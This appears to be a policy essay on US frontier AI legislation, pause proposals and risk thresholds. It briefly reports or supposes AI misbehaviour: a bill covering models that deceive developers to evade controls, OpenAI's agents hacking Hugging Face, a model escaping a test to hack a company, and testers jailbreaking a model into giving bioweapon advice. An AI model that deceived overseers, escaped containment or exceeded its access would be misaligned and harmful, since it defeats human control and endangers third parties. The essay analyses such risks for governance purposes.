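The Commerce Department could not block a model on its own. As Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, it would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would settle every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving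 the model alone. This seems a little overstated, since a court could hardly decide whether the trigger applied without considering that harm. But the draft does not say how a judge who had found a risk of mass casualties should weigh it against a company's losses.

The evaluators would be private bodies that register with Commerce. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. According to Hashim, they could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued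 securities paid them for the ratings.

Hashim also thinks the draft improves in some ways on the main bill then before Congress. It has good provisions on companies' security, and it addresses containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthropic's caution about giving officials full discretion is easy to understand after the June order against Fable 5. Under the draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a bypass of the model's safeguards created an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or dozens of casualties. It would probably have failed, because Anthropic could point to weaker models with the same ability. The draft would also bar every other agency or official from suspending a model. It would therefore have protected Anthropic well against an order the company considered arbitrary, but it would have protected a careless developer nearly as well, even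 if that developer's model was dangerous in a way that evaluators could not yet prove.

The FAA, by contrast, did not have to win a court case before it grounded the 737 MAX. Boeing could have challenged the order afterwards, but the aircraft would normally have stayed grounded in the meantime. An AI law could similarly let the agency issue a short-lived order, with a quick hearing before a judge. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders without leaving the public unprotected until a court ruled.

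After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some other objections.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have since gone further than either company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford count three serious frontier AI bills as of early December 2026, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

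The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. It grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released in June. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in the House in July, relied on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government recognizes to check a developer's models or practices. A new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee these organizations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The under secretary would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks.

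The July bill also defined a "critical safety incident" broadly. The definition covered theft of a model's weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm. It also covered a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, if this happened outside a planned test and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. As the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, most of these triggers require no harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. The commentary also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would have reported every year on whether the audit industry was still independent of the companies it audited.

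Trahan has since published a revised version. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline included civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger".

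The newest proposal is the MONITOR Act, which Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, announced on December 3 in a statement distributed by Targeted News Service. Some months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

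| Proposal | Who tests | What a model needs before release | Who can stop it | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | A finished evaluation, or an expired deadline | Only the developer | Replaces state laws on the same risks |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators that certify themselves | No federal safety standard to meet | A federal court, if Commerce shows an imminent risk above the trigger | Replaces state laws on frontier AI |
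| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standard to meet | The government, if the model is dangerous | Leaves stronger state laws alone |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with safety standards set by the government | The commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Leaves stronger state laws alone |
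| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approval | The government, by withholding approval | Leaves stronger state laws alone |

The bills disagree most sharply about who should do the testing. Private organizations can hire quickly and pay well, and competition between them might produce better methods. But if developers choose their own testers, Bullock's worry about cheap and easy audits applies to FRONTIER and MONITOR as well. The quality of the tests would then depend on how strictly the government licensed the organizations. Khan doubts that the private route is worth the trouble, at least for now. There are only about five frontier developers, and a government team could be faster and more independent than an industry of assessors that doesn't exist yet. This supports SAFE's approach, although the government would need things it now lacks, including access to the models,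 the latest testing methods and people who know how to use them.

Because FRONTIER has no binding standards, officials could respond to a danger that nobody had thought of when Congress passed the law. But a developer would have less warning of what might get its model blocked, and an official who wanted to punish a company could more easily invent a reason. Government-set standards like SAFE's reduce both problems, but they take time to write.

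SAFE would regulate companies' internal activities the most. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, so they could find a dangerous ability before a company's staff had spent weeks using the model. OpenAI's proposal would also cover internal use, but through periodic assessments rather than tests before each new model went into service. SAFE would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and his co-writers read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a model broke out of a test and hacked another company, the victim would have a much clearer claim than under existing law.

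The bill's great weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If a president signed the bill in June 2027, developers would work without most of its standards until December 2028. Some delay is hard to avoid, since the government would need time to write standards and hire evaluators. But developers would release several generations of models in those 18 months. Congress could shorten the gap by requiring companies to give evaluators access at once and adding the standards later.

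### One disputed test under three systems

The differences between these systems are easiest to see when a model's test results are ambiguous, because all of them would allow a clearly safe model and few companies would insist on releasing a clearly lethal one.

Suppose a company finishes a model in March and wants to release it in April. Testers get around its safeguards in a few of several hundred attempts and obtain advice on making a biological weapon. Of the four biologists who read the advice, two think it would help a competent terrorist and two think it leaves out the difficult steps. The company says a rival's model, already on the market, gives similar answers. Some of this resembles the argument over Fable 5, but the stakes are higher.

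Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would report the disagreement and might recommend stronger safeguards or another month of tests. The company could accept the advice, or it could publish the findings, explain why it sided with the two less worried biologists, and release the model in April as planned. If CAISI was still divided when its deadline passed, the company could release the model without even having a finished evaluation to answer.

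If the SAFE AI Act had been fully in force, evaluators inside the company would have seen the result before employees began using the model. If the government's standard required safeguards to withstand a certain number of attacks, the model would pass or fail on that count, whatever the biologists thought. If the standard referred more loosely to serious help with biological weapons, a government official would have to choose between the experts. The commerce secretary could also block the model as unacceptably dangerous. The president can dismiss the secretary, so the outcome might differ from one administration to the next.

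During the first 18 months, the secretary could rely on little except the emergency power. A finding that divides the experts probably would not show a serious and immediate danger, so the company might well release the model in April after all.

Under the MONITOR Act, an independent verification organization would run the tests, and the company would need approval before it could release the model. Officials who were unsure could delay the release while they asked for more evidence, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

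None of these results is always right, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the two worried biologists are right, and that if they are, releasing the model would cause $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. Another month of testing would settle the question, but would cost the company $300 million in lost sales and its customers $200 million in lost benefits. Society should wait, since $500 million is less than $1 billion. But a company that expected to pay for only a tenth of any harm would compare its $300 million loss with an expected payment of $100 million and release the model, which OpenAI's plan would allow.

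If the chance of harm were only 1%, the expected harm would be $200 million and waiting would cost more than it saved. A licensing official might still insist on the extra month because of the same one-sided pressure the FDA faced.

Liability could bring a company's decision closer to the one society would make, by making the company pay for more of the harm. That is a reason to combine SAFE's liability rules with any system of testing, including OpenAI's. Liability works less well for the worst cases, because no company could pay for the damage.

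The choice between the systems depends on which mistake people fear more and how good the tests are. If tests were accurate and quick, licensing would have few drawbacks. Today's tests are uncertain, so a licensing body would hold back some harmless models, while a body without a veto would let some dangerous ones through. A power to block falls in between, but depends heavily on officials being willing to use it.

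### Developers as authors of the rules

Two of the five proposals come from companies that would have to obey them, which makes critics suspicious. Khan notes that OpenAI defines safety narrowly, as protection against catastrophes such as biological attacks or loss of control. The definition leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the concerns behind most existing AI regulation and a source of continuing costs for companies that sell AI products. Khan calls the choice both defensible and convenient. Tests and audits might also make it harder for start-ups to reach the frontier, depending on where Congress set the threshold and who paid. OpenAI says that rules aimed only at the most capable systems would spare smaller firms, but this remains an intention until someone specifies the threshold.

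The suspicion about Anthropic has more to do with its circumstances. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out in June that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk. By October the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. The company's own proposals give this some support. Its June framework called for government to be able to block or reverse deployments, but its October draft set so many conditions that the government could rarely have done either.

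In a statement in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company replied that the bill was no departure because it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers. OpenAI answers the general objection in its blueprint, saying that governments must ultimately determine the rules and that it expects policymakers and technical experts to work out the details. Company involvement is also useful in practice, because companies know where tests fail and which rules they could evade, and a law written without them would probably contain mistakes that they could have pointed out. Schiff, who has since introduced a licensing bill, wrote in September that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation".

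Khan responds that Congress needs to be able to develop its own policy, because merely ratifying companies' proposals would not be very democratic. So far Congress has not merely ratified them. All three bills include a power to block, which OpenAI left out of its proposal and Anthropic attached conditions to, and none of the bills overrides stronger state laws, even though both companies wanted that. This is encouraging, though lobbying may still change the bills before either chamber votes.

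Companies may have more influence over the tests than over the statute. Someone has to decide how many attempts a tester gets, which tasks stand in for building a weapon and what score counts as a failure. These choices would determine whether the imagined model above passed, but they would attract much less attention than a bill does. For now, the people who know most about them work for the developers, and a regulator without its own experts would have to accept the companies' judgment on many of them.

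## The case for slowing or stopping until the public has decided

Under any of these testing systems, developers would keep building new models while officials learned how to judge them. Some people doubt that the public can catch up that way, and think powerful AI is compatible with democratic decisions only if it develops more slowly. They disagree about who should slow it down. One group wants a law that stops the most dangerous development until the public has agreed to it. The other, which includes the heads of several leading developers, wants the companies themselves to slow down, with some help from government.

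### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at almost every mental task, until most scientists agree that developers can do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, later quoted the statement in a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

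Sanders also quoted a March 2023 open letter whose signatories wanted developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wrote that decisions about such risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". No leading developer paused. The 2025 signatories wanted two conditions met, however long that took, rather than a pause measured in months.

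Scientists could in principle meet the first condition with enough evidence, but the second would still apply. Even if researchers proved that a superintelligent system would always obey its owner and never help anyone build a weapon, a company could still use it to replace most office workers, and a government could use it to watch every citizen. Some people would also rather not share the world with something so much more capable than they are. These objections don't depend on the system malfunctioning, so safety tests can't resolve them.

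Nobody could opt out of an economy that superintelligence had transformed. This seems a good reason to ask the public beforehand, though it doesn't settle how strong their support should be. A fair objection is that people rarely approve of a technology before they have seen it work. In vitro fertilization alarmed many people before the first birth in 1978, and it later became ordinary medicine. If doctors had needed strong public support first, they might have waited a long time, and delay can do harm. But doctors could try the procedure with a few willing couples, and anyone who disliked it could decline.

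### Sanders's two bills

Bernie Sanders announced the data center bill in March 2026 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. He said the country could not let "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy, according to his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

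The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress had passed certain laws. These would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth with the public, and keep new data centers from raising electricity bills. Most of these terms have little to do with whether anyone can control the technology, so the bill is in effect a detailed version of the second condition. But it would mainly restrict the growth of computing power, because developers could go on training and releasing models in existing data centers.

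Sanders's second bill goes much further. He introduced it on September 23 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it faced long odds in the Republican Congress.

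The summary defines superintelligence so broadly that the ban could cover products people use every day, though its sponsors intend it for future systems. The definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale in 2026 arguably meet it, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of superintelligence. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

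Sanders has kept pressing for both measures. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and said that although the experts' fears might be misplaced, he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

### Slowing by choice

Developers have their own reasons to want more time. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone loses ground to the others, so all of them keep going. Employees of several leading companies signed a statement that month, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government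 to support an international effort to make slowing possible.

Amodei took up the idea on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that two things had persuaded him. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

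He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show these dangers, and he believed that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

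He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slowing would leave more time for public deliberation, but this was a secondary reason. None of the three steps would make companies wait for a public decision, and he said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted Congress to regulate its speed. Under one of his five principles for legislation, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This rule is narrower than the SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI limit the growth of capabilities in general. Amodei also accepted that government should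 be able to block training and internal deployment as well as releases, which goes well beyond the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October.

Anthropic itself delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

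### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland, who works there, published the estimate a day after Amodei's essay, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. The forecasters compare the dates at which dangerous capabilities arrive with and without the delay, and they report the median because the results depend on many uncertain assumptions.

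The number is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, with help from existing models, and the later run benefits from those improvements. The six-week delay therefore sets back AI capabilities by only about 5–7% of that time.

A wait before using new models for research has a larger effect because it affects the feedback through which AI accelerates its own development. Lifland's figures are again medians, and they assume the wait continues throughout that period of acceleration.

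| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A legal wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The second row is also based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

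Nobody can check the forecasts yet. Lifland also favours a full pause, so he is not a neutral judge of smaller measures, but he does say the model probably understates the six-week delay a little. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was security and alignment work, and all six weeks count towards that work.

Voluntary measures on this scale may make the next model safer, but they won't give the public time to decide whether it wants that model. Congress can do nothing useful with an extra two or three days, and even five months is less than the 18 months most of the SAFE AI Act would take to come into force after a president signed it.

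### Competition with China

Amodei's main objection to a halt is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States halted until Congress had passed a law and an agency had written rules, it would probably lose that lead unless China slowed down too. Americans could then be exposed to powerful Chinese models that they cannot control by voting.

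One answer from supporters of a halt is Sanders's (2026) argument in *Pause AI Development NOW* that a superintelligence beyond human control would be "humanity's problem" rather than an American or a Chinese one. If so, it matters little who builds it first. This argument is persuasive about loss of control but much less so about misuse. A system that reliably obeyed the Chinese government would be a danger to other countries because of that obedience. How much weight the race with China deserves therefore depends partly on which risk is larger.

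In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei gives too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. These reasonable questions suggest that a short pause might be less risky than people fear, but they don't show that a long one would be safe.

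A halt could also include measures to slow other countries. Sanders's data center bill would forbid exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. That would slow China's AI development to the extent that it depends on American chips, and give other governments a reason to adopt similar laws.

An agreement with China would deal with the problem more directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, have proposed an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. Because the two governments don't trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent for this when they let each other's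 inspectors onto missile sites under a 1987 treaty. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but a small team working on better training methods would be much harder to find than a missile.

Lifland thinks slowing down only in the United States would not be enough, because making superintelligence safe will take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

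China might not read a pause that way. After Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public just days earlier. A halt that Congress imposed on every American company would be harder to dismiss as a business tactic. So far the two governments have agreed on much less. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

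### The antitrust suit

If slowing alone would put an AI company at a disadvantage, companies could agree to slow down together, though such an agreement may be illegal. On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, making subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

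The lawyers built the complaint almost entirely from public statements, without leaked documents or confidential witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

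Praising a competitor's essay is fairly weak evidence of a deal to slow down, since companies may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately. A statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, is more useful to the plaintiffs. He confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to move.

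If AI companies did agree to slow down or stop, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. An antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a possible barrier to weighing safety against lost competition. Most of the contributors opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The Justice Department, for example, can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

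An exemption looks politically difficult in any case. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of the industry also oppose the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

None of this prevents a halt imposed by law. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption. Companies that obey the same statutory limit have not made an agreement with each other. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle mainly to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, without elected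 lawmakers.

### An unelected decision to slow down

Voters did not choose Amodei to decide whether AI development speeds up or slows down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would restrain anyone. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors. Evaluators at an AI company would either be paid by the industry or earn far less than the people around them and eventually apply for jobs there.

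Part of this criticism is weaker since September, because Amodei asks Congress in his second essay to make evaluators compulsory and give government the power to block. The criticism still applies to everything Anthropic has done voluntarily. Its chief executive set the length of the delay and can end it, and nobody outside the company can require more.

An unelected decision to slow down needs less justification than an unelected decision to speed up, at least when one company makes it for itself. A company that waits usually leaves the public free to choose later, whereas one that releases a dangerous model, or publishes its weights, may not. Companies also have no duty to build a more powerful model by a certain date. An agreement among all the leading developers to slow down would need more justification, because patients and businesses waiting for better AI would have no other supplier.

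*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points to the companies' investors, who have bet heavily on speed. It cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments of that size can afford a six-week delay much more easily than a two-year one, so if the public wants a long delay, it will almost certainly have to require it.

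### How a halt would end

People who propose a halt usually say more about how it would begin than how it would end. An early plan for developers, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), was fairly clear about the end. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would resume once they had put precautions in place and reached certain safety thresholds, but the public would have no part in that decision.

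| Proposal | What stops | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Nobody named |
| Data center bill | Building and upgrading of AI data centers | New laws, one of which expressly ends the moratorium | Congress and the president |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Advanced AI development | An agency with rules and a review process | In practice, probably the agency |
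| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Nothing short of repeal | Congress and the president |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of one model | Better security and alignment | Anthropic |

The Statement on Superintelligence is the most ambitious of these about public consent, but it is also the least specific about how to establish it. A few prominent scientists will probably always disagree, so someone has to decide when a consensus is broad enough. Public buy-in is no easier to establish, because the United States has no national referendum and poll results can change in a month. Congress would presumably have to decide whether these conditions had been met, unless it named another body to do so.

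The data center bill does give Congress that role. Because 41 senators can stop most legislation, a minority can prevent a halt from starting. Once it had started, a minority of the same size could also block the law ending it, or the president could veto that law. A halt meant to wait for the public's decision could therefore continue even if most voters and most members of Congress had come to support building again.

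A weakness of Sanders and Casar's pause is that its length could depend on the president, who would choose the head of the new agency, subject to Senate approval. The president could try to end the pause quickly by having the agency adopt minimal rules, or could prolong it for years by leaving the rules unfinished.

Congress could instead set an end date and require a vote to extend the halt. Stock exchanges similarly stop trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so that nobody has to decide in a panic, and most of these halts end automatically after 15 minutes. An end date would prevent a temporary halt from becoming permanent through inaction, but developers would need only 41 senators to block an extension. Developers could also keep researching during the halt and release much stronger models the day after it expired, unless the law covered research too.

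A fairer arrangement might guarantee a vote in each chamber before the end date, with a simple majority deciding whether to continue. Congress has long used guaranteed majority votes for trade agreements, though either chamber can change its own rules. Scientists could report on safety before the vote, and members would then have to say publicly whether their constituents were ready to go ahead.

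## Can experts settle how much risk is acceptable?

In a vote on whether to end a halt, scientists would estimate the danger and legislators would decide whether to accept it. Legislators would still have to make that decision even if testing became very good, because tests can measure a model's risk but can't establish how much risk is acceptable.

Engineers' own standards make safety depend on society's values. ISO Guide 51, which guides people who write international safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and it ties the tolerable level to "the current values of society". *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on military systems, describes a gap between those values and the numerical criteria engineers can use, and warns that society may still reject a system that meets its criterion. Bridge safety seems like a question for experts alone mainly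 because the argument about how strong bridges should be was settled long ago.

### Reading society's values from accident statistics

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a way to discover those values without asking anyone. He assumed that, through long experience, people had reached a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. Planners could then infer that balance from accident records and apply it to new technologies such as nuclear power.

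Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in dollars per person for activities such as skiing, driving and using electricity. People seemed willing to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they chose them than when someone else imposed them. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

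In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different answers. His curve for imposed risks had only four points, and he had placed one of them, natural disasters, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. Without that point, the accepted risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. For voluntary risks, the best fit was a power of 1.8. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Under a cube law, that tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000. Otway and Cohen still thought that people care whether they can avoid a risk, but doubted that any simple formula could express how much.

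Better data would help with this, but Starr's method has a deeper problem. *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, argues that people accept a risk only as part of an option. They choose the option because its costs and benefits, taken together, seem better than those of the alternatives they have. A family may live beside a chemical plant because it could afford no other house, yet the family would count in Starr's statistics as having accepted the danger. A risk can also become unacceptable if someone invents a safer alternative. Deciding which options to compare, which consequences to count and how much each one matters requires value judgments. The book examines professional judgment, extrapolation from the past and formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis, and finds that none avoids these value judgments.

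AI developers already reason about options when they argue that a model adds little to the danger from models already on sale. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers disagree about what to compare a new model with. Some use human performance, and others use their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release looking unreasonable. A company also has fewer options than the public. Congress could make every American developer wait, but a company usually can't make its rivals wait, so it may take their models as given.

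### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers mostly decide whether to proceed by looking at what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this approach with one based directly on risk. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known virus. A risk threshold is a stated probability and size of harm that counts as too much, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

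A risk threshold expresses what people care about, but using one requires a trustworthy estimate of the risk. Capabilities are easier to test, though a dangerous ability may lead to little harm if few people want to misuse it or the safeguards are good. Koessler and colleagues therefore wanted developers to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They considered regulators the most legitimate body to set the acceptable level of risk.

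An example with invented numbers shows how the translation could work. Suppose Congress decides to tolerate a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a model helps someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that ten groups a year would try. The model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in a million, since ten times that is 1 in 100,000. Developers would estimate how capable a model must be to give that much help and keep their models below that level. How many groups would try and how much a model would help them are factual questions, but Congress would have chosen the limit of 1 in 100,000.

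Testing alone can't confirm numbers that small. If testers attack a model's safeguards 300 times and never succeed, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in a million, they would need about three million failed attempts, all similar to what real attackers would do. Software can make millions of attempts, but attackers may still think of something the testers didn't.

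Analysts can go further by breaking an attack into steps and estimating each one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose doing this with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money. AI can make the messages more realistic, tailor them to each victim and increase their number, but it can also improve the filters that catch them. Analysts give each of these factors a probability and update the network when new evidence arrives. Two experts who reach different totals can then see which step they disagree about. But for a kind of attack that has never happened, many of these probabilities will still be best guesses.

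Jackson and colleagues also compared the cyber thresholds that companies had published by the end of 2025. Amazon's threshold was about helping an attacker who had roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Magic, a small developer, asked among other things whether its model made it at least ten times cheaper to find unknown software flaws. xAI had no threshold for hacking and relied on a "basic refusal policy". Many of the thresholds were only weakly linked to evidence, and there was no authoritative set.

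In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still described risk modelling for frontier AI as "nascent", although one team had applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk. Developers often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice requires to allow for abilities that testers missed. There is also no established way to combine the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control into a single judgment about a model. In aviation, by contrast, the United States limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight hours.

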